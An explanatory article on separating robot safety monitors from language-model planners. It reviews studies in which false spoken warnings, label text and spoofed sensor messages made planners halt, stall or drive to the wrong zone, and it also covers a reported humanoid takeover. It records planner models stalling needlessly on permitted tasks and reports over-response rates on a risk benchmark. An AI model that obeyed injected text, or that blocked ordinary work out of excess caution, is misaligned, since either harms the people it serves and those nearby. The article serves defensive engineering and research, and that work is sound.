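# Isolating safety monitors from language-model planners in robots that receive unauthenticated inputs

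## What are a robot's planner and safety monitor, and what does isolating them mean?

Some robots use a language model as their *planner*, the component that chooses their actions. The model receives a person's request along with camera images and other sensor data, and it returns the robot's next step, such as driving to a room, picking up a cup or waiting. A *safety monitor* is a component that checks the robot's state or its proposed actions and can block, change or stop those actions. When the monitor intervenes, a simple *fallback controller* may take over to bring the robot to a safe state or keep it there.

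Earlier robots mostly followed fixed, hand-written logic. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) dates the move away from this to systems such as SayCan, which matched a language model's suggestions to the skills a particular robot had. Commercial robots, such as Unitree's Go2 robot dog, now take spoken orders through language models (Steinberg and Gal, 2026, *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*).

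The planner also receives *unauthenticated input*, which is data whose sender the robot has not verified, such as overheard speech, signs and labels on boxes. If the same model also decides whether a situation is dangerous, false text can make the robot act unsafely or stop for no reason. *Isolation* means that, for the same physical state and proposed action, untrusted text and planner failures cannot change or disable the monitor's decision.

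### From a spoken sentence to the wheels

One example is a delivery robot that carries parcels around an office building. It has a microphone, a camera, a sensor that measures the distance to nearby objects, and telemetry from its motors (wheel speed, current, temperature). A receptionist puts a parcel on it and says, "Take this to room 214."

1. The microphone turns the sound into a stream of samples.
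2. Speech-to-text software, on the robot or in the cloud, turns the samples into a transcript. It also removes noise and hesitations and adds punctuation.
3. The planner processes the transcript together with its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the camera image. Its output is a named action with parameters, here "go to" and "room 214". The simulated household robot that Steinberg and Gal tested had 25 such actions, and its planner attached a short "thought" with its reasoning to each choice.
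4. An action translator converts the named action into calls that the robot's software can execute, in this case a route and a target speed.
5. A controller follows the route and computes new wheel speeds many times a second.
6. The motors turn the wheels. The sensors register the result, which goes back to the planner for its next decision.

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take audio input, describes models that process sound directly instead of using a transcript. They take the sound as continuous features or discrete audio tokens. Such a planner gets tone of voice as well as words, but speech from the receptionist and a passing stranger still reaches it through the same microphone.

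A monitor can sit at more than one point on this path. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer that monitors perception, planning and control and can intervene at two points. A *decision gate* between the planner and the action translator can reject a plan and request another, for instance if the route to room 214 crosses a freshly mopped floor. An *action gate* between the controller and the motors can slow or stop the wheels when the distance sensor detects someone half a metre ahead. This is a position paper, so it argues for the layout without measuring how well it works.

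Simple monitors of the action-gate type already exist. The documentation page *Collision Monitor Node* describes one in Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots. The monitor takes sensor readings directly, bypassing the software that maps obstacles and plans trajectories, and it can slow the robot or trigger an emergency stop. It runs on an ordinary processor and has no hard real-time safety certification, so it isn't certified to always respond in time. A newer page, Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, also describes a Collision Detector, which runs a similar check but only sends a message. The detector may be useful for logging, but it isn't a safety monitor in the sense used here, because it can't block anything.

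### Why the planner cannot vouch for what it reads

The transcript of "Take this to room 214" is the same whether the receptionist, a visitor or a loudspeaker said it, because the speech-to-text software discards most of what might have distinguished them. Steinberg and Gal tried instructing the model to act only on registered voices, but note that no model can follow this instruction from text alone. Authentication has to happen at the speech-to-text stage, where the audio is still available. They also tested a set-up in which an upstream component marks each speaker as verified or unknown, though the marks are only as reliable as that component. In another set-up, the operator types orders, so that only ambient speech arrives as audio.

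Voice is weak evidence of identity even before transcription, because recordings, synthetic speech and voice conversion can all reproduce it. NIST, the US standards institute, prohibits voice comparison in its digital-identity guidelines but allows other biometrics alongside a physical authenticator. Those rules cover government online services rather than robots, but a delivery robot that trusted a familiar voice would face the same forgeries. Even if the robot identified the speaker correctly, the instruction might not be meant for it. The receptionist might have been on the phone, telling a colleague where to take something else. Wang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a function of the source, the intended addressee, the requested operation and the context. They define a security failure as a case where the robot's estimates of the source and addressee permit an operation that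 the true values would not.

A language-model planner has no built-in way to enforce a separation between its trusted instructions and everything else it reads, because it predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from all the text so far, whatever its origin. In a database, by contrast, a parameterised query fixes in advance which part is the command, so the database engine can never execute the rest, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers mark untrusted passages for language models with delimiters, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends these measures as good practice but says they are not a hard security boundary.

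Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A standard model converts every token into a vector through one lookup table, and the vector has no tag for its source. A given word therefore starts out as the same vector in the operator's instructions and in overheard speech. They then ask how well any classifier could recover the source from the model's internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error is

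P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical, which makes the best classifier no better than a coin toss, and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible classifier would still be wrong 5% of the time.

The raw vectors clearly overlap because both kinds of text share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the vectors also overlap deeper in the network, where each one reflects its context. This assumption is the weak point of the argument, because a well-trained model might learn to separate the two kinds of text in those deeper layers.

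The evidence so far suggests that language models don't reliably use role tags to tell where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal states. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only how the tags themselves affect those states. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Under the correct tags, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. When the whole conversation was tagged as user text, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so their style outweighed the tags. This case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the paper reports the same pattern in others. A later model may do better, but a safety case would need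 to show that it does so every time.

Pant and colleagues prove that the model cannot base its control decisions only on the *meaning* of untrusted text, unaffected by how someone has encoded it. Even a model that could do this could still stop the delivery robot in response to a false warning in plain words, because the warning's meaning calls for a stop. Better separation inside the planner would therefore not be enough. The theorem does not apply to designs in which a mechanism outside the model makes the control decision, and David C likewise recommends deterministic safeguards, without a language model in them, that limit what the system can do.

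### Three kinds of isolation

Isolating a monitor from the planner involves information, execution and authority, and isolation can fail in any one of these while holding in the others. Putting the monitor in a separate box on the architecture diagram doesn't by itself isolate it.

*Information isolation* means that untrusted text cannot influence the monitor. Feeding the monitor the transcript breaks this isolation. Untrusted text can also influence the monitor less visibly, through the *world model*, the robot's stored description of places, objects, people and its own state. Suppose a visitor claims that a corridor is empty, the planner records the corridor as clear in the world model, and the monitor uses the world model to set the robot's top speed. The visitor has then raised the speed limit, even though the monitor never received the transcript.

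*Execution isolation* means that a planner crash or overload cannot stop or delay the monitor. It fails if both programs share a processor and the planner uses up the computing time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 60 centimetres if its braking decision comes 400 milliseconds late, and in a corridor that can be the whole safety margin. An attacker might overload the processor this way on purpose. Wang and colleagues cite work in which crafted speech makes a speech recogniser do far more computation than normal. They also note that researchers have hardly tested such attacks on complete systems, from sensing through to action, so it is unclear how much delay one would cause in a working robot.

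*Authority isolation* means that the planner cannot bypass or reconfigure the monitor. Suppose a technician added an action that reduces the minimum clearance the monitor enforces, so that the robot could get through a narrow door, and left it on the planner's list. Any text that influences the planner could then change the clearance too. The technician could just as easily leave behind a bypass, such as a test connection from the planner's software straight to the motor driver. Kim and colleagues include non-bypassability in their definition of a guardrail, requiring every proposal that could affect execution to pass through the guardrail before reaching the hardware.

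A monitor on its own chip, with its own power supply and sole control of the brakes, is well isolated in execution and authority. But if that chip runs a second language model that reads the transcript, the monitor has no information isolation. The two models may also share blind spots, so one misleading input could defeat both. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event defeats two safeguards that were assumed to fail independently. Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible, but they concede that this is hard to ensure when both are large models from overlapping sources.

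### Safety, authorization and availability

What the monitor protects also needs pinning down, since a robot can go wrong in ways that call for different checks.

Physical safety requires the robot to brake if someone steps out of a doorway, regardless of who sent it or why. Authorization fails if a stranger tells the robot to bring the parcel to the street exit and it does so, even if it avoids everyone on the way. A distance sensor can't detect this failure, because every movement was safe. Availability fails if a false spoken warning halts the robot in an empty corridor. Nobody is hurt and nothing is lost, but the parcel doesn't arrive. Steinberg and Gal study attacks on availability, which stopped their simulated robot in nearly every trial under the worst conditions they tried.

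These goals conflict. A robot that never moves is very unlikely to hit anyone, but it can't do its job. One that ignores its microphone can't be fooled by a false warning, but it will also miss a real one. Stopping isn't always safe either. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule that simply forbids hot objects near children would make the robot stop there, still holding the pan. The delivery robot would create a milder version of this problem if it stopped where it blocked a fire exit.

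### What the monitor must still see

An isolated monitor still needs some connection to the planner so that it can check the planner's proposed actions. Huang and colleagues observe that a command to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The monitor therefore needs both the proposed action and a measurement of the physical state, and it should get that measurement directly from sensors rather than through the planner.

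The interface between the planner and the monitor should therefore be narrow. At the action gate, the planner's proposal can consist of just two numbers within fixed limits, forward speed and turning rate, so that it cannot carry text. The monitor compares these numbers with the distance readings and passes them on, reduces them or replaces them with a stop command.

At the decision gate this takes more care, since plans contain names and places. The delivery robot's planner can send an action from one fixed list and a room number from another, and the monitor can reject anything else. The planner should not send its "thought", because that may repeat whatever the planner has just read. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' monitoring layer works from explicit plans, trajectories and commands, and uses the planner's internal representations only if the designers have deliberately exposed them.

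Even with isolation, untrusted text can influence the monitor's verdicts indirectly, because it can change what the planner proposes, and a different proposal may get a different verdict. Isolation ensures only that the same action in the same physical situation gets the same verdict. It can't ensure that the robot completes its task. If a false warning leads the planner to propose standing still, the action gate receives a speed of zero, which passes every check in an empty corridor, and the robot doesn't deliver its parcel.

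## What happens when untrusted speech reaches the model that decides whether to stop?

In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal measured how often false spoken warnings make a planner halt or stall. Their simulated household robot had no separate safety monitor, so one language model both read the warnings and decided whether to stop. They call the attack *semantic denial of service* because it works through the meaning of a few words that resemble a genuine alert, rather than by overloading a computer as an ordinary denial-of-service attack does. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't try to make the robot do anything dangerous.

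### How the experiment worked

Steinberg and Gal simulated the robot with a prompt, a list of its actions and computer-generated photographs of rooms, most with people present. They tested the model at single decision points in household conversations of three to eight turns. At each point they gave it a photograph, the conversation so far, the current task and a log of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. They wrote a short warning into that log as text, without playing any sound or using a speech recogniser.

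The fifteen warnings, in English and Chinese, were orders to stop or reports of a hazard. The four vision-language models were Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A script read the chosen action from each answer. Another language model classified the answers the script couldn't parse, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

Each model ran under seven *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer writes. The baseline prompt treated audio as trustworthy. The other six each added a policy for handling spoken warnings, such as ignoring them or checking them against the camera image.

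Besides the arrangements with labelled speakers and with typed orders, the researchers tested one in which the operator's orders and all other speech reached the model in the same audio log.

They report a *hard-stop rate*, the share of trials in which injected text makes the robot halt, and a *disruption rate*, which also includes trials in which the robot raises a false alert or stalls instead of advancing its task. A robot that replies to every warning and then waits without fetching anything has a hard-stop rate of zero, but those trials count toward its disruption rate.

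### Fewer hard stops, but continued stalling

The table shows how the prompts performed against the five warnings that caused the most hard stops in the study. Steinberg and Gal report the average hard-stop rates, and the average disruption rates were calculated from their figures for the four models.

| Policy in the system prompt | Hard stops, four-model average | Disruption, four-model average | Hard stops, Qwen3-VL | Disruption, Qwen3-VL |
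|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust audio (baseline) | 67.6% | 72.1% | 84% | 96% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% | 94% | 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% | 28% | 86% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% | 45% | 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% | 28% | 100% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% | 10% | 98% |
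| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% | 6% | 87% |

The last two prompts cut the average hard-stop rate from 67.6% to 11.7% and 9.1%, but the average disruption rate fell only from about 72% to about 41% under both. Counting hard stops alone therefore makes these prompts look like better defences than they are. Much of the gap between the two rates comes from Qwen3-VL. When its prompt told it to distrust audio, it halted in 10% of trials but failed to advance the task in 98%. In most of the trials where it didn't halt, it chose the "acknowledge" action, in which it noted the warning, explained that it wouldn't act on it, and did nothing else in that step.

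Some of this stalling was unrelated to the attack. Steinberg and Gal also ran control trials without an injected warning, and Qwen3-VL's 98% stall rate was 31.5 percentage points above its control rate. This implies that the model stalled in roughly two thirds of the control trials. Only about a third of the 98% is therefore attributable to the false warnings, and the rest shows that this prompt works poorly with this model.

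The control figures for Qwen3-VL are inconsistent, however. One passage gives a range of 9.8% to 59.8% across the prompts, which excludes the implied value of 66.5%, and another reports that the model acknowledged something in 5% to 25% of control trials. The comparison is clearer for the other models, because InternVL's control disruption stayed below 4% and Gemini's ranged from 4% to 18%. Hard stops occurred in under 0.5% of control trials, so the injected warnings caused nearly all of the hard stops in the table.

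The distrust prompt worked better on two models. Gemini halted in 5% of attack trials and showed no further disruption. GPT-5-Nano halted in 1.7% and had disruption of any kind in 26.7%, though the paper describes the net effect on both models as near zero after subtracting the control rate. A developer who tested only on Gemini could reasonably have concluded that the prompt solved the availability problem.

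The same developer might have misjudged the other prompts too. Telling InternVL to check warnings against the camera image raised its hard-stop rate from 45% to 71%. Telling it to act only on registered voices raised the rate to 57%, and the same policy raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 84% to 94%. The study doesn't explain these reversals, but they mean that developers have to test a prompt again on each model, and probably on each update of a model.

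The prompt with the best average in the table required three consistent warnings, but it seems to have been tested with only one warning at a time, because the paper reports the experiments with several warnings separately. A model that followed this policy would have ignored any lone warning by design, including a genuine shout from a person in the robot's path.

### How the choice of trials changes the figures

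The 67.6% baseline comes from a strong attack. Across a wider set of warnings, the undefended models halted in only 9.6% to 40.4% of trials. Orders to stop worked far better than reports of a hazard, and reports that the camera image could contradict rarely caused a hard stop.

Such reports still caused disruption. With all seven prompts pooled and all speech in one log, one report of a hazard that a camera can't see made the robot halt in 5% of trials but disrupted it in 59%, the highest disruption rate of the fifteen warnings. The disruption rate counts telling a person about an invisible danger the same as a pointless stall, though a household robot that does this has arguably done the right thing, even if the task has to wait.

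The effect of warnings also varied by language. The two models from Chinese laboratories responded most strongly to orders in Chinese, and the two from American companies to orders in English. A test in only one language would therefore have understated the problem for half the models.

Steinberg and Gal also ran four-turn conversations in which the model could see its own earlier answers. Under the baseline prompt, Qwen3-VL halted on 87.0% of the turns with a false injected warning, and InternVL on 78.2%. They compare these with single-turn rates of 28.2% and 17.6% and conclude that conversation makes the attack three to four times as effective.

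That conclusion depends on which single-turn rates serve as the baseline. Compared with the rates for the five strongest warnings, the rate in longer conversations barely changes for Qwen3-VL (84% to 87%), rises for InternVL (45% to 78%), and falls for Gemini (71% to 63%) and GPT-5-Nano (70% to 24%). The paper doesn't state which warnings the longer conversations used, so the choice of warnings may explain part of the amplification. Still, earlier turns gave no dependable protection. Under the distrust prompt, hard stops in these conversations fell to between 0% and 16.5%, but disruption ranged from 30.7% for Gemini to 78.7% for InternVL.

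For one prompt, the four-step reasoning check, the paper's text gives hard-stop rates of 16.3% for Gemini and 56.0% for Qwen3-VL, but its table gives 12% and 28%. A different selection of trials could explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't mention one. The discrepancy makes the ranking of the prompts in the middle of the table less certain than the gap between the baseline and the two strongest prompts.

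### What happens to genuine warnings

A defence against false warnings is useful only if the robot still responds to real ones. *Hazard retention* is the share of real warnings the robot still responds to after a defence is added. Steinberg and Gal found that, under the distrust prompt, hazard retention was below 7% in all four models and 0.6% in GPT-5-Nano, the model that best resisted the false warnings.

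There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a genuine warning and a false one produce the same transcript, and the camera image is also the same because the hazard is out of view. The model then has identical inputs in both cases. If it stops with probability *p* on those inputs, then

hard-stop rate = hazard retention = *p*

when stopping is the response that counts. Any prompt that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. The two rates can separate only if the model receives something that differs between the cases, such as a motor temperature, a distance reading or reliable evidence of who spoke.

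The argument is stronger than the measurements behind the 7% figure. The paper reports hazard retention only in its text, gives no rate under the baseline prompt for comparison, and says little about how the genuine warnings differed from the injected ones. These omissions matter because hazard reports had little effect to begin with. In the experiments on multiple warnings, a single injected hazard report made the robot halt in only 5.2% of trials. If genuine reports had a similarly weak effect before any defence, a retention rate below 7% would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that the prompt had caused the loss.

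Steinberg and Gal claim more broadly that every prompt that reduced attacks also suppressed responses to genuine hazards. They give figures by model only for the distrust prompt, so for the other five the claim rests mostly on the argument above. That argument is weakest for the camera check, because a visible hazard gives the model different inputs than an attack does. But a camera can't confirm an overheating motor or a person approaching from behind.

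### Four proposed causes

Steinberg and Gal trace the attack to four features of the robot's design, each of which has an ordinary purpose.

The first is that language models learn to associate safety language with stopping. In Qwen3-VL, the main source of this association is more likely ordinary instruction-following than *safety alignment*, the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers ran a version of the model from which its developers had removed the internal directions linked to refusal, and it halted in 14.5% of attack trials, against 13.8% for the original. Removing the alignment also made the model much worse at its job, with disruption in 65% to 95% of control trials. The test covered one model family, and the other three models might differ.

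The second cause is the unauthenticated audio channel. The three arrangements for routing speech were meant to measure its effect. With all warnings and prompts pooled, hard-stop rates were 4.9% to 14.0% in the two arrangements where orders came as audio and 2.2% to 3.9% in the one where the operator typed them.

The paper describes the typed arrangement in two ways, so it is unclear what this difference shows. In the methods section, the false warning appears in the audio log while the operator types, but in the discussion it arrives in the operator's own text message. If the methods section is correct, giving the operator a separate channel helped the model discount ambient speech. If the discussion is correct, models just responded less to a warning that didn't look like sensor data.

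Marking the speaker as unknown cut InternVL's hard-stop rate from 11.8% to 4.9%, but Gemini's rose from 8.1% to 10.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 12.2% to 14.0%. GPT-5-Nano's barely changed. A *provenance label*, a record of the channel through which data entered the system, evidently does little by itself when the planner can ignore it. Verifying the speaker is a separate problem.

The third cause is that the model had no physical measurements, such as motor temperatures, and could check a warning only against the photograph. This fits the results, where the hazard report that caused the most hard stops concerned something inside the robot that no camera could show. A temperature sensor would have shown whether that report was true.

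### Two warnings from the same source

The fourth cause is the combined effect of several warnings. Safety engineers rightly treat independent signals as stronger evidence than a single signal. For example, a fire is much more likely if smoke and heat sensors both trigger than if only one does. Steinberg and Gal suggest that language models reason the same way about different warnings that arrive through one microphone, even though one person or loudspeaker may have produced them all.

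Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake could be. Let *L* be the number of times more likely a warning is during a real emergency than otherwise. For two independent warnings,

odds after both warnings = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an emergency at a given moment is 1 in 1,000 and that *L* is 20 for each warning. One warning raises the probability to about 2%, and two independent warnings raise it to about 29%. If one loudspeaker plays both warnings, the second adds no evidence, so *L*₂ is 1 and the probability stays at about 2%. A transcript doesn't show that the two warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

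The experiment used six of the strongest warnings at single decision points and compared different warnings with repetitions of the same one. GPT-5-Nano halted in 96.7% of trials with two different warnings and in 69.4% when the same warning appeared twice. The rates were 90.0% and 45.8% for Qwen3-VL, and 65.8% and 35.8% for InternVL. Gemini's rates were almost the same with two warnings (77.5% and 75.0%) but differed more with three (98.3% and 80.0%). The paper describes variety as two to four times as effective as repetition in one place, and two to eight times in another. The halt rates support a smaller effect, at most about double for two warnings and 2.7 times for three.

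Another possible explanation is that two different warnings give the model two chances to meet one it is sensitive to. Steinberg and Gal tested this by pairing warnings of the same kind and of different kinds. Two orders to stop produced a hard stop in 28.0% of trials, compared with 31.3% for an order and a hazard report. With three warnings, the rates were 37.6% for the same kind and 45.3% for different kinds. Hazard reports are much weaker than orders when used alone, so mixed pairs should have done worse if only the number of chances mattered. This favours the corroboration hypothesis, though the difference of about three points between the pairs is modest.

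The models' written reasoning is also consistent with corroboration. It included at least two types of signal in 63.0% of the halts after different warnings and in 46.1% of those after repeated ones. However, written reasoning may not reflect what determined the action, and the researchers present corroboration as a hypothesis. Confirming it would require studying the models' internal workings.

### How far the findings reach

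Steinberg and Gal limit their claims to the model's decisions. They didn't use a physical robot, so the study can't show how long a real one would stand idle, or whether its navigation software would continue along a route the planner had already sent. The false warnings also didn't have to be picked up in a noisy room and transcribed by a speech recogniser. They argue that short, common warnings transcribe well, which is plausible but untested here.

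The models tested are another limit. GPT-5-Nano is small, and newer versions have replaced Gemini-3-Flash. A more capable planner might be better at weighing a warning against the scene. However, there is some evidence that current models still lean towards caution. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models recognise and respond to physical risk, reports over-response rates of 41.7% on single scenes and 26.3% on longer sequences for GPT-6 Astra, and 49.2% and 42.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates are for risk in general and don't show how either model would treat a false spoken warning.

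All six defences were also instructions to the same model that the attack had influenced. The study gives good reason to look for protection outside the prompt. The researchers expect authentication before transcription, hardware interlocks or a dedicated safety classifier outside the planner to work better, but they tested none of these. Some designs already move part of the decision elsewhere, such as *VoiceGuard* (2026), a voice interface for a wheelchair-mounted arm that handles the spoken stop on the device.

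### Labels, microphones and range readings

False text can also send a robot somewhere it shouldn't go. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this in June 2026 on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. It ran ROS 2, open-source software through which a robot's components exchange messages. The planner received text from an object's label and had to send the robot to one of two zones. An attack succeeded if the robot drove to the wrong zone, which is a failure of authorization.

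The main comparison used five language models and three kinds of false text, with 100 runs of each. On average, the robot went to the wrong zone in 83.5% of runs. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3n, which has about four billion parameters, both failed in every run. Two mid-sized models never failed with one kind of false text but failed in every run with the other two. Dorzhiev concludes that size alone doesn't protect a model, but doesn't claim a trend because the five models also differ in family, training and hosting service.

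Small samples would have hidden some of this. For one kind of text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed in all of the first five runs but in only 61 of 100 runs overall. The overall figure may be too low, because about 15% of the runs timed out when the hosting service was busy, and the study counted these as unsuccessful attacks.

The tests of individual input channels were narrower:

- For the visual channel, text-recognition software read five generated images, one of them blurred, and preserved the content each time. This shows that false text on a sign can reach the planner. It says less about real signs at an angle or in poor light.
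- For the audio channel, a speech synthesiser read the false text aloud and the Whisper speech recogniser transcribed it once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then received the transcript in 30 runs of each kind. The robot went to the wrong zone in every run for two kinds and in 29 of 30 for the third, where the exception was a timeout.
- For the sensor-context channel, false distance readings entered the robot's internal messages. Software converted them into a written description of nearby obstacles, which became part of the planner's standing instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs, including 30 in which the description still listed a clear way ahead.

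Dorzhiev also filtered text before it reached the planner, using fixed rules and a second language model. The filter stopped every attack of a known type and none of 20 harmless commands, but it let the attack through in 10.2% of trials with disguised attacks.

The sensor-context attack requires more access than speaking to the robot or showing it a sign. The attacker must already be able to send messages inside the robot, which ROS 2 allows unless someone has turned on its authentication. Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same access would let an attacker command the wheels directly. The test was meant to find out whether the planner would notice implausible sensor data, and the planner did not notice it.

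Keeping the transcript away from a safety monitor does not protect the monitor's distance readings. A monitor that subscribed to the same unauthenticated messages as the planner would receive the same false obstacles or, worse, a false report that the path was clear.

### When the speech recogniser gets it wrong

The robot's transcript can be false even when nobody is attacking the robot. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) lists following a bystander's instructions and acting on an ambiguous reference among the main risks for robots that take audio input. The speech recogniser also introduces errors.

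According to the abstract in AI Digest's *When Robots Mishear Us*, researchers in an August 2026 study added simulated recognition errors to two existing robot safety tests, SafeAgentBench and POEX. They found that the errors could lead models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors left the sentence's structure intact but made its harmful meaning more ambiguous, so a model that would refuse a clearly worded dangerous request may accept a garbled version. Because the errors were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this would happen in a kitchen or warehouse.

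Some automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors are much more likely than others to precede a wrong action. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) studied voice agents that call software tools and counted how often a wrong action followed each type of transcript error. A wrong action followed in 20 of the 42 transcripts with a negation error (48%), compared with 34% for errors in numbers, 29% for names and other entities, and 9% for minor function words. Some transcripts contained several errors, so these figures are associations and don't measure the effect of each error. None of the agents was a robot, but the pattern is easy to apply to one. Dropping the "not" from an order about where to drive turns a prohibition into a command, while a missing "the" rarely changes the meaning.

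Recognition errors don't offer much protection against false text. In Dorzhiev's audio test, Whisper transcribed one attack with a word error rate of 91.7%, and the robot still followed it in 29 of 30 runs. Whisper also lost the second clause of the harmless command, so recognition errors can damage legitimate orders without making the robot any safer from false ones.

A planner that processes sound directly skips the transcription step. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 systems on decisions that should depend on how something is said as well as on the words. Among the 23 systems that could also work from their own transcripts, using the audio reduced unsafe execution by an average of 12 percentage points without increasing needless caution, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 11. On the same cases, the four leading systems still acted unsafely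 about 15 percentage points more often than human volunteers. Tone may help a planner distinguish a frightened shout from a casual remark, but it does not help the planner tell whether a shout is live or recorded.

### Taking over a commercial robot

The experiments described above were simulated or involved no robot. In December 2025, researchers from the security firm DARKNAVY demonstrated attacks on commercial robots. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, a short trade-press item, reports that attackers could take full control through voice commands or wireless links. It also reports that compromised robots at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, passed the attack to other robots.

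The fuller news account, Qiao's (2025) *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a takeover but does not mention voice. It reports that DARKNAVY's Qu Shipei gained control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its handheld controller and rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's conference abstract, *Skynet Starter Kit*, names weaknesses in radio links, cloud services and the robots' onboard AI agents. The only public evidence that speech alone was enough for a full takeover is therefore a brief secondary report.

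In the takeover that Yicai witnessed, the attacker gained direct control of the motors, so the language model's decisions no longer mattered. This failure differs from one in which a planner believes a false warning. A safety monitor would have helped only if it could still intercept the attacker's commands before they reached the motors and ran on hardware the attacker hadn't also taken over.

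## How can a simple controller overrule the planner without reading text?

A monitor at the action gate has to calculate, from measurements and numerical commands alone, whether the robot could still reach a safe state after carrying out the proposed command. It doesn't have to establish whether a warning is true or who spoke.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this is the *Simplex architecture*. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade the software of factories and defence systems without shutting them down. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced a pole, and audience members inserted bugs of their choice into the control software. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

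Simplex has three parts:

- The *high-performance controller* does the job well but comes with no guarantee. In the delivery robot, this is the planner together with the software that turns its actions into wheel speeds.
- The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. On a wheeled robot it may do nothing except brake.
- The safety monitor decides which of the two controls the motors.

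The monitor's decision depends on whether a state is *recoverable*, meaning that the fallback controller could keep the robot safe from then on. Some states are safe for the moment but not recoverable. A robot that is 20 cm from a wall and needs 35 cm to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The monitor therefore has to intervene while recovery is still possible, in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

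1. The monitor reads the robot's speed and the surrounding distances from the sensors.
2. It receives the proposed forward speed and turning rate.
3. It predicts the robot's state at the end of the cycle if the motors carry out that command.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
5. If the predicted state isn't recoverable, or no fresh command has arrived, the fallback controller takes over. It can still succeed, because the previous cycle's check ensured that the current state is recoverable.
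6. The monitor returns control once the robot is well inside the recoverable region.

Sha's rule in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* is to always reject a command that might lead to instability and otherwise give it the benefit of the doubt. The monitor therefore doesn't need to know whether a command is correct, which suits a language-model planner because nobody can specify the correct next action for every possible request. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had complex new flight software and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. Under the new software, the aircraft was supposed to stay within the conditions that the older laws could handle.

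More recently, researchers have put neural networks in the high-performance role. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this on a small wheeled rover. The rover's monitor used only lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and never received the camera images. Of three zones around the rover, the monitor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

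When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the speeds requested by the network, the monitor slowed the rover whenever it came too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate. But the monitor's response didn't depend on why the requested speed was too high, so it would have been the same if false text had misled a planner.

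### A stopping rule for the delivery robot

For the delivery robot driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, a state is recoverable if the robot can stop within the gap ahead. Let *v* be its speed, *τ* the reaction delay and *a* the deceleration when it brakes. The robot travels *vτ* before the brakes act. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*):

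stopping distance = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot stops in 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 m. At 1.5 m/s it needs 0.71 m, about twice as far, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A monitor that used this formula alone could still let the robot hit a wall. The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the planner's last command may still be accelerating the robot. If the motors can accelerate it at *b*, its speed when the brakes act is *v* + *bτ*, and the rule becomes:

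stopping distance = *vτ* + ½*bτ*² + (*v* + *bτ*)²/(2*a*)

With *b* also at 2 m/s², the robot covers 0.11 m during the delay and another 0.36 m while braking, for a total of 0.47 m. If the monitor waited until the gap was 0.35 m, the robot would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The monitor should therefore assume the greatest acceleration the motors can deliver, plus a margin for measurement errors.

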